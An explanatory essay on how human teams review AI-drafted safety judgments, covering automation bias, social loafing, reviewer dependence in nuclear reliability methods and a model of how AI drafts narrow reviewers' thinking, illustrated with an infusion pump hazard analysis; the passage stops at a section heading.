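# Team review of AI-drafted safety judgments: automation bias, shared responsibility and who should check what

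## What changes when an AI tool writes the first draft

People whose work affects safety have to write down judgments such as which faults in a device could injure a patient, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a change to a program is safe to release. In the past, a specialist usually wrote the first version and colleagues reviewed it. Now an AI tool often writes the first version, called an AI draft, and people check it. An organisation worried about mistakes in the draft can have several people check it instead of one. Each extra reader might catch what the others missed, but might also read less carefully because others are checking too.

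Hazard analysis is one of the jobs that have begun to change in this way. Engineers look for circumstances that expose a patient or user to a possible source of harm, and for the causes, as described in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, 2014 guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator. The work is systematic and tedious, which makes a language model attractive. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran five models on three systems, one of them an infusion pump. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which an analyst maps what controls a system and asks how each command could be unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe commands per system, and GPT-4o listed 45.

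All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and a long list can contain padding, so these counts do not show which of today's tools are best. They do suggest that a reviewer can infer little from a tidy document, because an engineer who receives 45 entries cannot tell from the page that another tool would have produced four times as many. The software around the models made them cover four types of unsafe command for every command on the map. But the models also drew the map, so if they omitted a command, there was no blank entry to alert a reviewer.

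The entries that do appear can also be wrong. According to Tetteh and colleagues, such tools are known to cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and to write safety requirements too vague to test. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine leading models on a benchmark built from industrial hazard analyses of cars. The models wrote plausible accounts of hazards but classified the risks unreliably. They tended to leave out the driving situation and to misjudge how well a driver could keep control. Plausible text around a wrong classification may make the error harder for a reviewer to notice. The benchmark covers only one malfunction, unintended drive force, so the findings may not apply to every hazard.

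### An infusion pump with two mistakes in its draft

Suppose a company asks an AI tool to draft the hazard analysis for a hospital infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs and other fluids to a patient at a set rate. Several engineers must check the draft before the company relies on it. The hazards in this invented example come from the FDA's guidance. Three rows of the draft are enough to show the problem.

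| Hazard | What the AI draft contains | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled flow of the drug | Causes: a broken valve, or a pump mounted far above the patient | The same causes appear in the FDA's guidance |
| Air in the infusion line | Cause: badly primed tubing. An audible alarm warns the nurse, so the pump needs no further protection | In the company's own test log, the alarm stayed silent in two runs |
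| Wrong dose value | Cause: the user presses the wrong key | One press of the right key can also register twice |

The last row leaves out key bounce, a fault in which one key press registers more than once. It has occurred in real pumps. In one case from the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a user programs 10 millilitres an hour and the device registers 100. *Human Error?* reproduces a notice in which Cardinal Health, the owner of the Alaris pump brand, warned hospitals that an intended rate of 4.8 could become 44.8 if the 4 registered twice. An engineer who reads the draft, agrees with every row and signs it has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The row on wrong doses may make the gap harder to see, because the topic looks covered.

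The row on air in the line can lead to a commission error, which means following a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it. The test log in the project folder contradicts the row. Silent alarms are also a known fault, and the FDA has published reports of pumps that gave no audible warning of critical problems such as a blocked line. An engineer who accepts the row has either not opened the log or has trusted the draft over it. By contrast, to catch the missing key bounce, the engineer has to think of something the draft doesn't mention.

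### Leaning on a machine and leaning on colleagues

Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A related problem is complacency, in which a person watches a machine less closely because it has usually worked well. An engineer who stops opening test logs after twenty sound drafts has become complacent, while one who opens the log, sees the silent alarm and still accepts the draft shows automation bias. The two often occur together, and both describe how a person uses a machine.

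Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels, or is, less answerable because others share the duty. The two need not occur together, since an engineer may work hard on the pump and yet feel that a missed hazard would be the group's failure. The reason for having several reviewers despite these effects is redundancy, which means having more than one person or system do the same check so that one can catch what another misses.

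The line between machine and colleague is less firm than these definitions imply. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the view of the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues that people may treat a computer as a member of the team and make less effort, as they might with a human teammate. If that is right, an engineer who checks an AI draft alone already has a teammate to leave the work to, and a human colleague would add a second.

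### The same events with and without an aid

People also overlook things when they work without a machine, so an error in an AI-assisted review does not by itself show automation bias. A fair test needs to present the same events with and without the aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded research, describes such a test with 80 students. Each student sat alone at a simplified flight simulator and used a joystick to follow a moving target, while also watching gauges and a map. The student had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials.

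Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could all have avoided both kinds of error.

Aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of its members followed all six. Yet they did better over the whole session, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

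| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct directions | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last entry in the third row is the total minus the other results. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which implies about 59%, and only the lower figure makes the column add up. Aviation Today's report on the 1999 journal version also gives 41% missed. In that report, 65% is the rate at which students followed wrong directives, which may be the source of the 65% in Skitka's discussion.

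With the aid, users therefore gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. At the rates in this experiment, the net gain would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five instead of the actual 12 in 100. That estimate assumes people would rely on a worse aid just as much, which is doubtful. It also counts every event equally, but in a hazard analysis, missing one cause of a tenfold overdose may matter more than getting a dozen rows about spilled fluid right.

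The aided students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors very well. Students who said in a questionnaire after the session that the aid let them off-load responsibility had made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The sample was small, with 39 respondents, and because they answered after making the mistakes, the correlations cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first. A student who had stopped watching the gauges might well report afterwards that the aid was there to watch them.

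Evidence on pilots suggests that professionals may not do better than the students in the simulator. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Time pressure is a more serious difference between the students and engineers. The students had ten seconds to notice a gauge before it reset, whereas an engineer may have days to read a hazard analysis. The extra time should help with the silent alarm in the test log. It helps less with key bounce, which, unlike the gauges, is not there to be seen.

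### Whether the effect persists with current AI tools

The simulator's aid was a crude alerting system. A modern language model produces well-written explanations and is right about far more things, which could lead people to rely on it either more wisely or more heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. The engineer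 in the pump example faces that extra effort, because disputing a row means spending an afternoon with the test logs, while agreeing with it requires only a signature.

Bengio and colleagues also report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. One study is limited evidence, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a company cannot assume that its engineers will remain as good at finding hazards unaided once they start working from AI drafts.

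The most favourable result comes from law. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, and someone at the court has to check that the papers support it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students, each working alone, reviewed debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. For half of the reviews, an AI assistant gave recommendations and quoted passages from the case file that students could look up. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms), and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

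The experiment also distinguishes over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Some students did accept wrong recommendations on points that unaided students judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad. Students with the assistant put in less effort and did better work, so a drop in effort does not prove harm. Whether it does harm depends on which effort people drop. Here, the quotations saved students from searching some 55 pages and left them the easier job of checking whether a passage supported a claim.

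It is unclear how much this should reassure anyone about the pump. Aided students rejected 82% of the cases with the gravest defects, those that should have blocked a judgment altogether, and unaided students rejected 73%, but each group had only 11 such cases, so the difference is a single case. The sessions lasted four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance may develop over weeks or months of use. The task was also unusually easy for the reviewer. All seven requirements were on the student's screen whether or not the assistant had handled them well, so the assistant could not leave one out. A hazard analysis has no such fixed list, so a draft can leave out whole rows, and those are the worst omissions.

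Careful human review is rare even without AI assistance. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had turned down none, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in six that should have blocked judgment. An overworked engineer who writes a hazard analysis from scratch also forgets things, so an AI draft with two mistakes may be better than what the company had before.

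### The question a second reviewer raises

Suppose the company keeps the tool and adds a second engineer to review the draft. This creates another chance that someone thinks of key bounce, perhaps because the newcomer once worked on a pump that multiplied doses. But both engineers read the same draft, so it can cause them to miss the same gap. Because each knows about the other, the first may also skim the rows about the keypad, expecting the second to study them, while the second assumes the first already has. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone.

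Adding a second engineer improves the review if at least one of the two is more likely to catch a given error in the draft than a single engineer who knows that nobody else will look. This has to hold even if each of the two makes only as much effort as people do when they know a colleague is also checking. Whether the improvement justifies the extra hours is a separate question. We can't tell by reasoning alone whether the benefit of redundancy outweighs the effect of loafing, so we need experiments to find out. Skitka's group ran one of the first, with crews of one and two people at the same simulator.

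## Deciding whether to add a second reviewer

Before the crew experiment, psychologists could have predicted either result. People often perform better when others are present, an effect called social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment that Skitka describes, 93% of participants came up with more word associations in company than alone. A second person at the simulator can also check the gauges. But company can distract people, especially from complex or unfamiliar work, and it makes social loafing possible. Hazard analysis is closer to complex work than to word association, so an engineer may gain little from another person's presence alone.

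### Crews of one and two students

The experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same simulator tasks as in the earlier experiment, and every crew had the automated aid. As before, the aid missed six events, gave six wrong directives and came with a warning about its reliability. In each pair, the pilot steered with the joystick and pressed every button. The co-pilot helped to watch the screen while solving 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

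Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six chances to make each kind. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both errors, a stronger claim than the data can support.

An experiment of this size can reliably detect only a large difference. Omission errors varied widely between crews (the standard deviation was 1.81), so with 48 crews of each size, the two averages had to differ by about 0.74 of an error to be statistically significant. If adding a second student had reduced omission errors by a quarter, or increased them by a quarter, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

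Skitka's experiment would very likely have detected the full theoretical benefit of redundancy. Crews missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two students each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about one time in ten, and the average would fall from 1.85 errors to about 0.6. Skitka's pairs almost certainly didn't come close to that reduction. A company could still hope for a modest gain from a second reviewer, but not as large a gain as a second independent machine would provide.

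Loafing is only one possible reason for the shortfall. The co-pilot also had sums to do. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who saw a gauge enter its red zone had to alert the pilot within ten seconds, before the gauge reset. Skitka reports no measure of how closely each student watched, so there is no way to tell whether a co-pilot loafed, was busy or spoke up too late. An engineer who has to fit a second review between other deadlines may be in a similar position.

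### Training as an alternative to a second person

The same experiment tested cheaper remedies. Each crew received one of three sets of instructions, which had a clearer effect on commission errors than crew size did:

| What the experimenters told the crew | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
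| You must check them, and here are the two errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Crews who heard about the two errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives than crews given the ordinary instructions. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, but this made no difference. None of the instructions significantly reduced omission errors.

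The evidence that explaining the errors works better than just ordering people to check is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. The report gives the test statistic for training as 12.80, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. With the lower figure, the difference between the averages of 3.84 and 2.59 is still significant, but the difference between 3.31 and 2.59 is not. Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives.

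For the infusion pump, this kind of training might therefore help with the silent alarm, but there is less reason to expect it to help with the missing key bounce.

Skitka also reports on a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which professional pilots flew a simulator in crews of two. The crews still showed automation bias. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many more errors of this kind a lone pilot would have made.

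### Pairs in a simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin measured how often each person checked the machine, which the student crew experiment had not done. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment with 36 people, nearly all students, who acted as operators in the control room of a chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and opened and closed coolant valves in the right sequence. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another ("temperature high", for example) and proposed a response.

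Operators checked a diagnosis by clicking on two readings and comparing them with what the system had reported. They could check only if they started within five seconds. Checking was easy, but it took attention away from their other two jobs.

Some participants did all three jobs alone. The others shared the supervision with a partner and did the rest alone. The experimenters introduced the partners and seated them side by side, with a partition between them and a rule against talking. They told the partners that only the team's performance would count, so both would get credit if either caught a fault.

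Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. Those with a partner each checked an average of 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the pairs covered an average of 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner fully checked, but this was not statistically significantly more than the 112 checked by people working alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

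The sample is too small to settle whether pairs check more than individuals. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked and individuals left 32, a reduction of about 40%, which would matter in a real plant if it held up. Judging from the published test, pairs could plausibly make anywhere from 6 fewer checks to 31 more than individuals. That range is probably too narrow, because the test treats the data as 36 separate scores. Some of the 36 people worked in pairs, so there should be fewer than 36 scores, and the test seems to have counted each pair's score twice.

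The drop in individual effort is better supported, both in this experiment and in earlier ones. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and had skipped diagnoses at random, a pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. On these averages, loafing removed roughly half the coverage a second person could have added.

The pairs were ahead during the first two of twelve blocks, each about four minutes long, but their lead almost disappeared after that. The automation made no mistakes in the whole session, which gave everyone a reason to check less. People with partners did check slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The session lasted just 48 minutes, so it can't show what happens over months. Still, a company that tries two-person review for a few weeks should not assume that the early results will last.

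A team also cannot find out whether reviewers check less when they have a partner by asking them. Participants with a partner knew that they shared the responsibility: their median agreement that they alone were responsible for the supervision was 1.5 on a four-point scale, against 4 for people working alone. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, or in how well they thought they had done. Participants with a partner checked a quarter less, but apparently did not think they were making less effort.

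### The effect of expecting individual feedback

The automation never failed in that experiment, so the researchers could count how often people checked it but not how many faults they caught. Other experiments from the Berlin group included failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), 46 people worked in a similar simulated plant. Some worked alone, some worked with a partner, and some worked with a partner knowing that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report back on it afterwards.

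Participants who had a partner and expected no feedback checked less than the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced the effect. According to Cymek and colleagues, neither this experiment nor a 2007 one by Domeinski and colleagues could show whether a pair still did better than one person, because people working alone performed so close to the maximum that a pair had little room to improve.

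In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) made that comparison in two further experiments. People who had a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' work combined, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

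This is the most useful result for an organisation considering a second reviewer, because it compares pairs who did the same monitoring task but differed in whether they expected anyone to look at their individual performance. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it could not have taught anyone to check better. Expecting it must have changed how hard people tried.

The result also fits a standard explanation of loafing that Cymek and colleagues cite, from the psychologists Karau and Williams. They argue that people work hard at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help achieve something they value. One diligent operator can check every diagnosis, so a partner's check may add nothing to the team's score. Individual feedback gives each person a reason to check regardless of what the other does.

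A company would find the arrangement hard to copy. The simulator recorded every click, and the researchers knew about every failure because they had created it. The pump company doesn't know which hazards its draft leaves out, so it can't tell an engineer that they missed key bounce until somebody else thinks of it or a pump delivers ten times the intended dose. It could record whether each engineer opened the test log, but that measures effort on only one kind of check, and people can open a file without reading it. The expectation of feedback was enough in a single session, but engineers who review drafts every month would notice if the feedback never came.

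### Programming with a partner and an AI assistant

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who, unlike the Berlin partners, could see each other work, and its results seem to point the other way. The participants were ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student spent 17 minutes on a programming problem in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI assistant, with a partner and one assistant whose exchanges both could see, and with a partner while each had a private assistant.

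| Arrangement | Felt responsibility to understand AI suggestions before using them (1 to 7) | Share of code written by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with an assistant | 2.80 | 23.1% |
| Partner and shared assistant | 6.05 | 1.4% |
| Partner and private assistants | 2.60 | 1.2% |

With the shared assistant, students felt far more responsible and copied far less. One said that with someone watching the prompts, it seemed necessary to "understand the code first, rather than just copypasting". Another did not want to look dependent on AI in front of a fellow programmer. If that is typical, people may put in more effort, not less, when a colleague can see how they use an AI tool.

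The feeling of responsibility cannot explain the whole drop in copying. Students with private assistants felt no more responsible than students working alone, yet the AI wrote almost none of their code either. A simpler explanation is that the students had a partner to ask. About 35% of their remarks were requests for information or help when they worked alone, but only 12% to 14% were when they had a partner.

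The effect was also uneven. One pair, who spoke little to each other, still took 56% of their code from the AI, which one of them put down to habit. Across the group, participants felt less responsible and took a larger share of their code from the AI in later tasks than in earlier ones, within a 90-minute session. This resembles the decline in checking among the Berlin partners. The figures are also rough, with an uncertainty range of 4.4% to 66.5% for the 23.1%.

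A bigger difficulty is that these students were learning to program, not verifying anything. Daryanto and colleagues did not measure how many wrong suggestions the students accepted or caught. Students who used less AI code may have thought harder, which is good in a class, or they may have ignored correct suggestions, which is under-reliance. They could always write the code themselves, and the assistant was instructed to offer hints before solutions, whereas the engineer with the pump starts from a finished draft. A student who copies from an AI may also look lazy to a friend, but an engineer who accepts the AI draft is following the company's procedure.

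The pairs didn't get more done either. They completed an average of 1.5 parts of a problem with the shared assistant and 1.4 with private ones, compared with 1.7 for students working alone. The differences were not significant, but each pair used two people's time. One student did say that her partner caught mistakes she "didn't even think twice about". A company hopes for the same from a second engineer, but the student was talking about her own mistakes, not the AI's.

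### When a second person is worth adding

The results differ less by industry or type of machine than by how the two people worked together:

| Arrangement | Effect on each person | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| One person acts, the other helps to watch while doing other work (Skitka) | Unknown | No detectable difference from one person |
| Both check, and only the team result counts (Cymek and colleagues) | A quarter fewer checks | Slightly more checks than one person, possibly by chance |
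| Both check, and only the team result counts (*Redundant Automation Monitoring*) | 25% fewer failures found | No better than one person |
| Both check and expect individual feedback (*Redundant Automation Monitoring*) | About the same as working alone | Better than one person |
| Friends write code with an AI that both can see (Daryanto and colleagues) | More felt responsibility, less AI code | No more work completed; effect on missed errors unknown |

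*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of people working with robots, helps to explain the pattern. It lists the conditions under which people loaf most: when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when their colleague performs well, and when both contribute the same thing. An ordinary two-person review of an AI draft can easily meet all of these. Both engineers read the same rows and sign the same page, and because most rows are fine, the review may come to seem of little value.

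The obvious choice of second reviewer is the company's best hazard analyst, but the first engineer may then do less, reasonably assuming that the expert will find whatever is there. People can also try to outdo their colleagues, but that too requires others to be able to see who contributed what.

The best reason to add a second engineer to the pump review may be that the second knows things the first doesn't. The experiments didn't test this. Both partners had the same training and information, so the results show only the effect of adding a similar reader. One engineer who has seen key bounce before may be more useful than two careful readers who haven't. Engineers with different knowledge should also be less tempted to loaf, since neither can assume that the other has checked the same things.

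Effort may also help less in a hazard analysis than it did in the experiments. In the Berlin plant, anyone who clicked on both readings had enough information to tell whether the diagnosis was right. In a hazard analysis, individual feedback could get both engineers to read every row of the draft, and the pump could still end up without protection against key bounce.

So for the pump company, the choice of person matters at least as much as the number of people. A second engineer is worth the hours if that engineer knows about faults the first does not, has time to look for them, and can get a row changed. The case is much weaker if the second engineer has the same background and signs between other jobs, and nobody will know which of the two read what. If that is the only help available, the company could start by teaching the first engineer about omission and commission errors. In Skitka's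 experiment, this training reduced commission errors, while adding a second student had no detectable effect.

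## Estimating how many more errors a second reviewer will catch

The simplest way to estimate how many more errors a second engineer will catch is to multiply the two engineers' chances of missing an error. Suppose each catches 70% of the errors in a draft. If they are independent, so that one engineer's miss makes the other's no more likely, both will miss 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3) and the pair will catch 91%. A third engineer raises the figure to 97.3%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses this calculation to show what redundancy could achieve in theory, but warns that people who do the same check are rarely independent.

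One reason is that some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose half the errors in the pump draft are easy, and each engineer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and each catches 45%. Each engineer still catches 70% overall. But the pair now catches only about 85%, even if the two never speak to each other, because most of the errors one engineer misses are hard ones, which the other may well miss too. Key bounce is probably one of the hard errors.

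### How much of the gain dependence removes

Nuclear plants rely heavily on one worker checking another, so people who assess accident risk there need a number for dependence, meaning how much the first person's missing an error raises the chance that the second will miss it too. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, proposed five levels. They range from zero dependence, where the second person's chance of missing an error is the same whatever the first person did, to complete dependence, where the second person misses everything the first one missed. Low, moderate and high dependence lie roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from zero to complete.

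*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the final 1983 edition of the handbook, whose method is called THERP. In the table, N is the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, and the last two columns assume that each engineer ordinarily misses 30% of errors.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | With N = 30% | Errors the pair catches |
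|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

An independent second engineer would add 21 percentage points. Low dependence removes a twentieth of that gain, moderate dependence a seventh and high dependence half. These fractions are the same for any miss rate, but the consequences are more serious for good reviewers. Two engineers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss one error in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one in 200 under high dependence.

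Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when people have similar training, status and responsibilities. When several people check a routine task one after another, they recommend assuming high dependence and giving no credit for more than two checkers, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may see the job as "make-work". So for two engineers with the same background, 80.5% is a more sensible planning figure than 91%.

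The handbook's best data on repeated checking come from an electronics factory, where experienced inspectors found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection they found essentially nothing new. An equally good, independent second inspection would have found about 25% of the defects, in addition to the first 45%. The actual gain was about 40% smaller, which implies a level of dependence between moderate and high. Swain and Guttmann expected people doing routine work to do less well, because these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

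They also saw a check that had become almost worthless. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while an assembler tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector, who eventually said it was fine. An analyst who made the usual assumption that this inspection would catch 90% of errors would have underestimated the risk tenfold.

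How someone checks can matter more than how many people check. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a person who checks routine work without written materials misses 20% of errors, while one who takes a measurement misses about 1%. Two people checking without written materials would together miss 12% under high dependence. These are rough estimates for plainly visible faults, but they suggest that one engineer who reruns the pump's alarm test may catch more errors than two who read the row about it.

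### Where the dependence levels come from

The levels have little evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann called them "interim values" and chose them to produce believable answers. They had discarded an earlier scale of about 25%, 50% and 75% because even its lowest step seemed to raise the risk too much. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the 1983 formulas unchanged for more than four decades, although Swain and Guttmann wanted later researchers to revise them.

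Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence using data from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. This suggests the low and moderate levels of dependence may be set too low, but each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. All eight pairs had at least one such trial, which pushes the estimates up. The data also concern successive actions by the same person, not one person checking another. A company would do better to estimate dependence from its own reviews. Until it can, it should try several levels and see whether the decision changes.

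Newer methods focus more on why two people would fail together. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence among plant operators to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information can correct it, but a change of crew may not, because the new crew can share the same assumptions. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe a method from the US electricity industry's research institute in which analysts must write down the shared cause that would make a whole group of actions fail.

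For the pump, the explanation might be that both engineers read "the user presses the wrong key", decide that the draft already covers wrong doses, and move on. Replacing one of them with another engineer who reads the same row may not help much, but giving one of them a file of past pump failures might.

### When every reviewer reads the AI draft first

The nuclear formulas describe how one person's miss relates to another's, but they don't account for a draft that influences both people. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models that influence mathematically. The "shadow" is the narrowing of a person's thinking after they read an AI-generated safety analysis, which makes them less likely to think of hazards the AI missed.

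Siddique measures quality as the share of a system's real safety problems that end up in the final analysis. A person working alone finds 85% of them (H), and the AI finds 65% (A). A person who reads the AI draft first still has those 65%, but becomes much worse at finding the rest, for four reasons:

| Effect of starting from the AI draft | Share of the person's ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The draft frames the problem, so some hazards no longer come to mind | 80% |
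| Checking the draft takes up most of the effort, which leaves less for a fresh search | 30% |
| The reviewer doubts and drops some findings that the AI did not make | 70% |
| Managers see how fast the AI is and cut the time for the whole analysis | 60% |

Siddique multiplies the four factors, which leaves about 10% of the person's ordinary ability (s). Someone who would normally find 85% of the problems now finds about 8.6% of those missing from the draft. The AI missed 35% of all problems, so the reviewer adds 3 percentage points and brings the total to 68%. With k reviewers, the total share found is A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − sH)^k], where A is the share the AI finds (65%) and H is the share one person would normally find (85%). Three reviewers reach 73%, and ten reach the 85% that one person would have found without the AI.

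In the other three arrangements, people do their main work before seeing the AI's analysis or without seeing it at all.

In independent analysis, the people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges their lists. The share of problems they find together is 1 − rb − (1 − r)(1 − H)^k(1 − A). Siddique assumes that 30% of problems (r) lie where everyone may share a blind spot, and that everyone misses 40% of those (b). Three people and the AI then find 88% of all problems.

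In tool augmentation, the AI only formats tables, fills in templates and cross-checks references to standards. Coverage is H(1 − ed), where e is the chance that the AI ends up doing part of the real analysis and d is the share of problems this affects. With e at 3% and d at 50%, coverage is 84%. The AI doesn't improve the person's coverage, but Siddique suggests that it could save 30% of the time spent on these supporting tasks.

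In human-initiated exploration, a person completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing. The formula is H + (1 − H) × a(1 − v)A. Siddique assumes that the person accepts 70% of the AI's valid additions (a) and that seeing the person's work reduces the AI's ability to find new problems by 30% (v). The result is 90%, the highest of the four.

### When reading the draft first does no harm

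Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be for one reviewer who reads its draft to do at least as well as a person working alone. The condition is A ≥ H(1 − s) / (1 − sH). Siddique gives the threshold as 74%, but the formula yields about 84% with the same values. If the AI found 74% of the problems, the reviewer would bring the total to only 76%, well short of the 85% a person finds alone. The AI has to be almost as good as a person working alone because the reviewer adds so little in this model.

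The condition is more useful for working out how much of their ordinary ability reviewers must keep to find the problems the AI misses. If the AI finds 65% of the problems, they must keep about 67%. Four losses of 10% each would leave 66%, which is slightly too little, so the warning does not depend on Siddique's severe figures. The warning depends much more on how many problems the AI finds. If it found 80%, reviewers would need to keep only about 29% of their ability. The useful number for the pump company is therefore how many real hazards its own tool misses.

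### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured the four losses in safety engineering, and Siddique presents the values as illustrations. The 30% for attention lowers the estimate the most and is the hardest to defend. It is right only if a reviewer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% of what a full search would have found. People usually find the more obvious hazards early, so the shorter search should find more than that. The law students who reviewed default judgments also did better with an AI's recommendations, although their fixed list of requirements protected them from the omissions that Siddique worries about.

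In other respects the model overestimates how much reviewers will catch. The formula treats reviewers as independent once they have read the draft, but the draft may lead them all to miss the same problems. If everyone missed the same fifth of the problems the draft omits, regaining 85% would take 12 reviewers instead of ten. Swain and Guttmann's rule gives no credit for checkers beyond the second, so under that rule no number of reviewers would be enough.

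The model also does not account for false findings. Siddique assumes that reviewers keep every correct entry in the draft, and the quality measure does not penalise wrong ones. An AI that listed every hazard it could generate, real or not, could score close to 100%. The pump draft's claim that an audible alarm makes further protection unnecessary would not lower its score, as long as the draft listed air in the line. The model therefore covers omission errors but not commission errors, and it does not penalise merging several long lists.

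Siddique's headline comparison is also uneven. The 88% for independent analysis comes from three people and the 68% for reading the draft first from one, yet Siddique attributes the whole gap to the way people and AI work together. The formulas give these figures for equal numbers of reviewers:

| Human reviewers | All read the AI draft first | All work independently of the AI and each other |
|---|---|---|
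| One | 68% | 84% |
| Two | 71% | 87% |
| Three | 73% | 88% |

Most of the gap remains. But the 84% for one person must be too low, because the same person finds 85% without the AI and the merged list keeps everything the person found. The formula adds shared blind spots to the problems the person already misses, so it effectively assumes the person finds only 77.5% alone.

Time pressure could erase the advantage over an unaided person. Siddique expects managers to cut the time for independent analysis by about 15%, but leaves that out of the formula. Including it would lower the result for one person and the AI from 84% to 81%, and the result for human-initiated exploration from 90% to 81%. A company that uses its AI tool to shorten the schedule may therefore end up with a worse analysis even if it chooses one of the better arrangements. Experiments on blinded checks are needed to replace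 the assumed values for how much people gain from working without seeing an earlier result.

### When another reviewer makes the review worse

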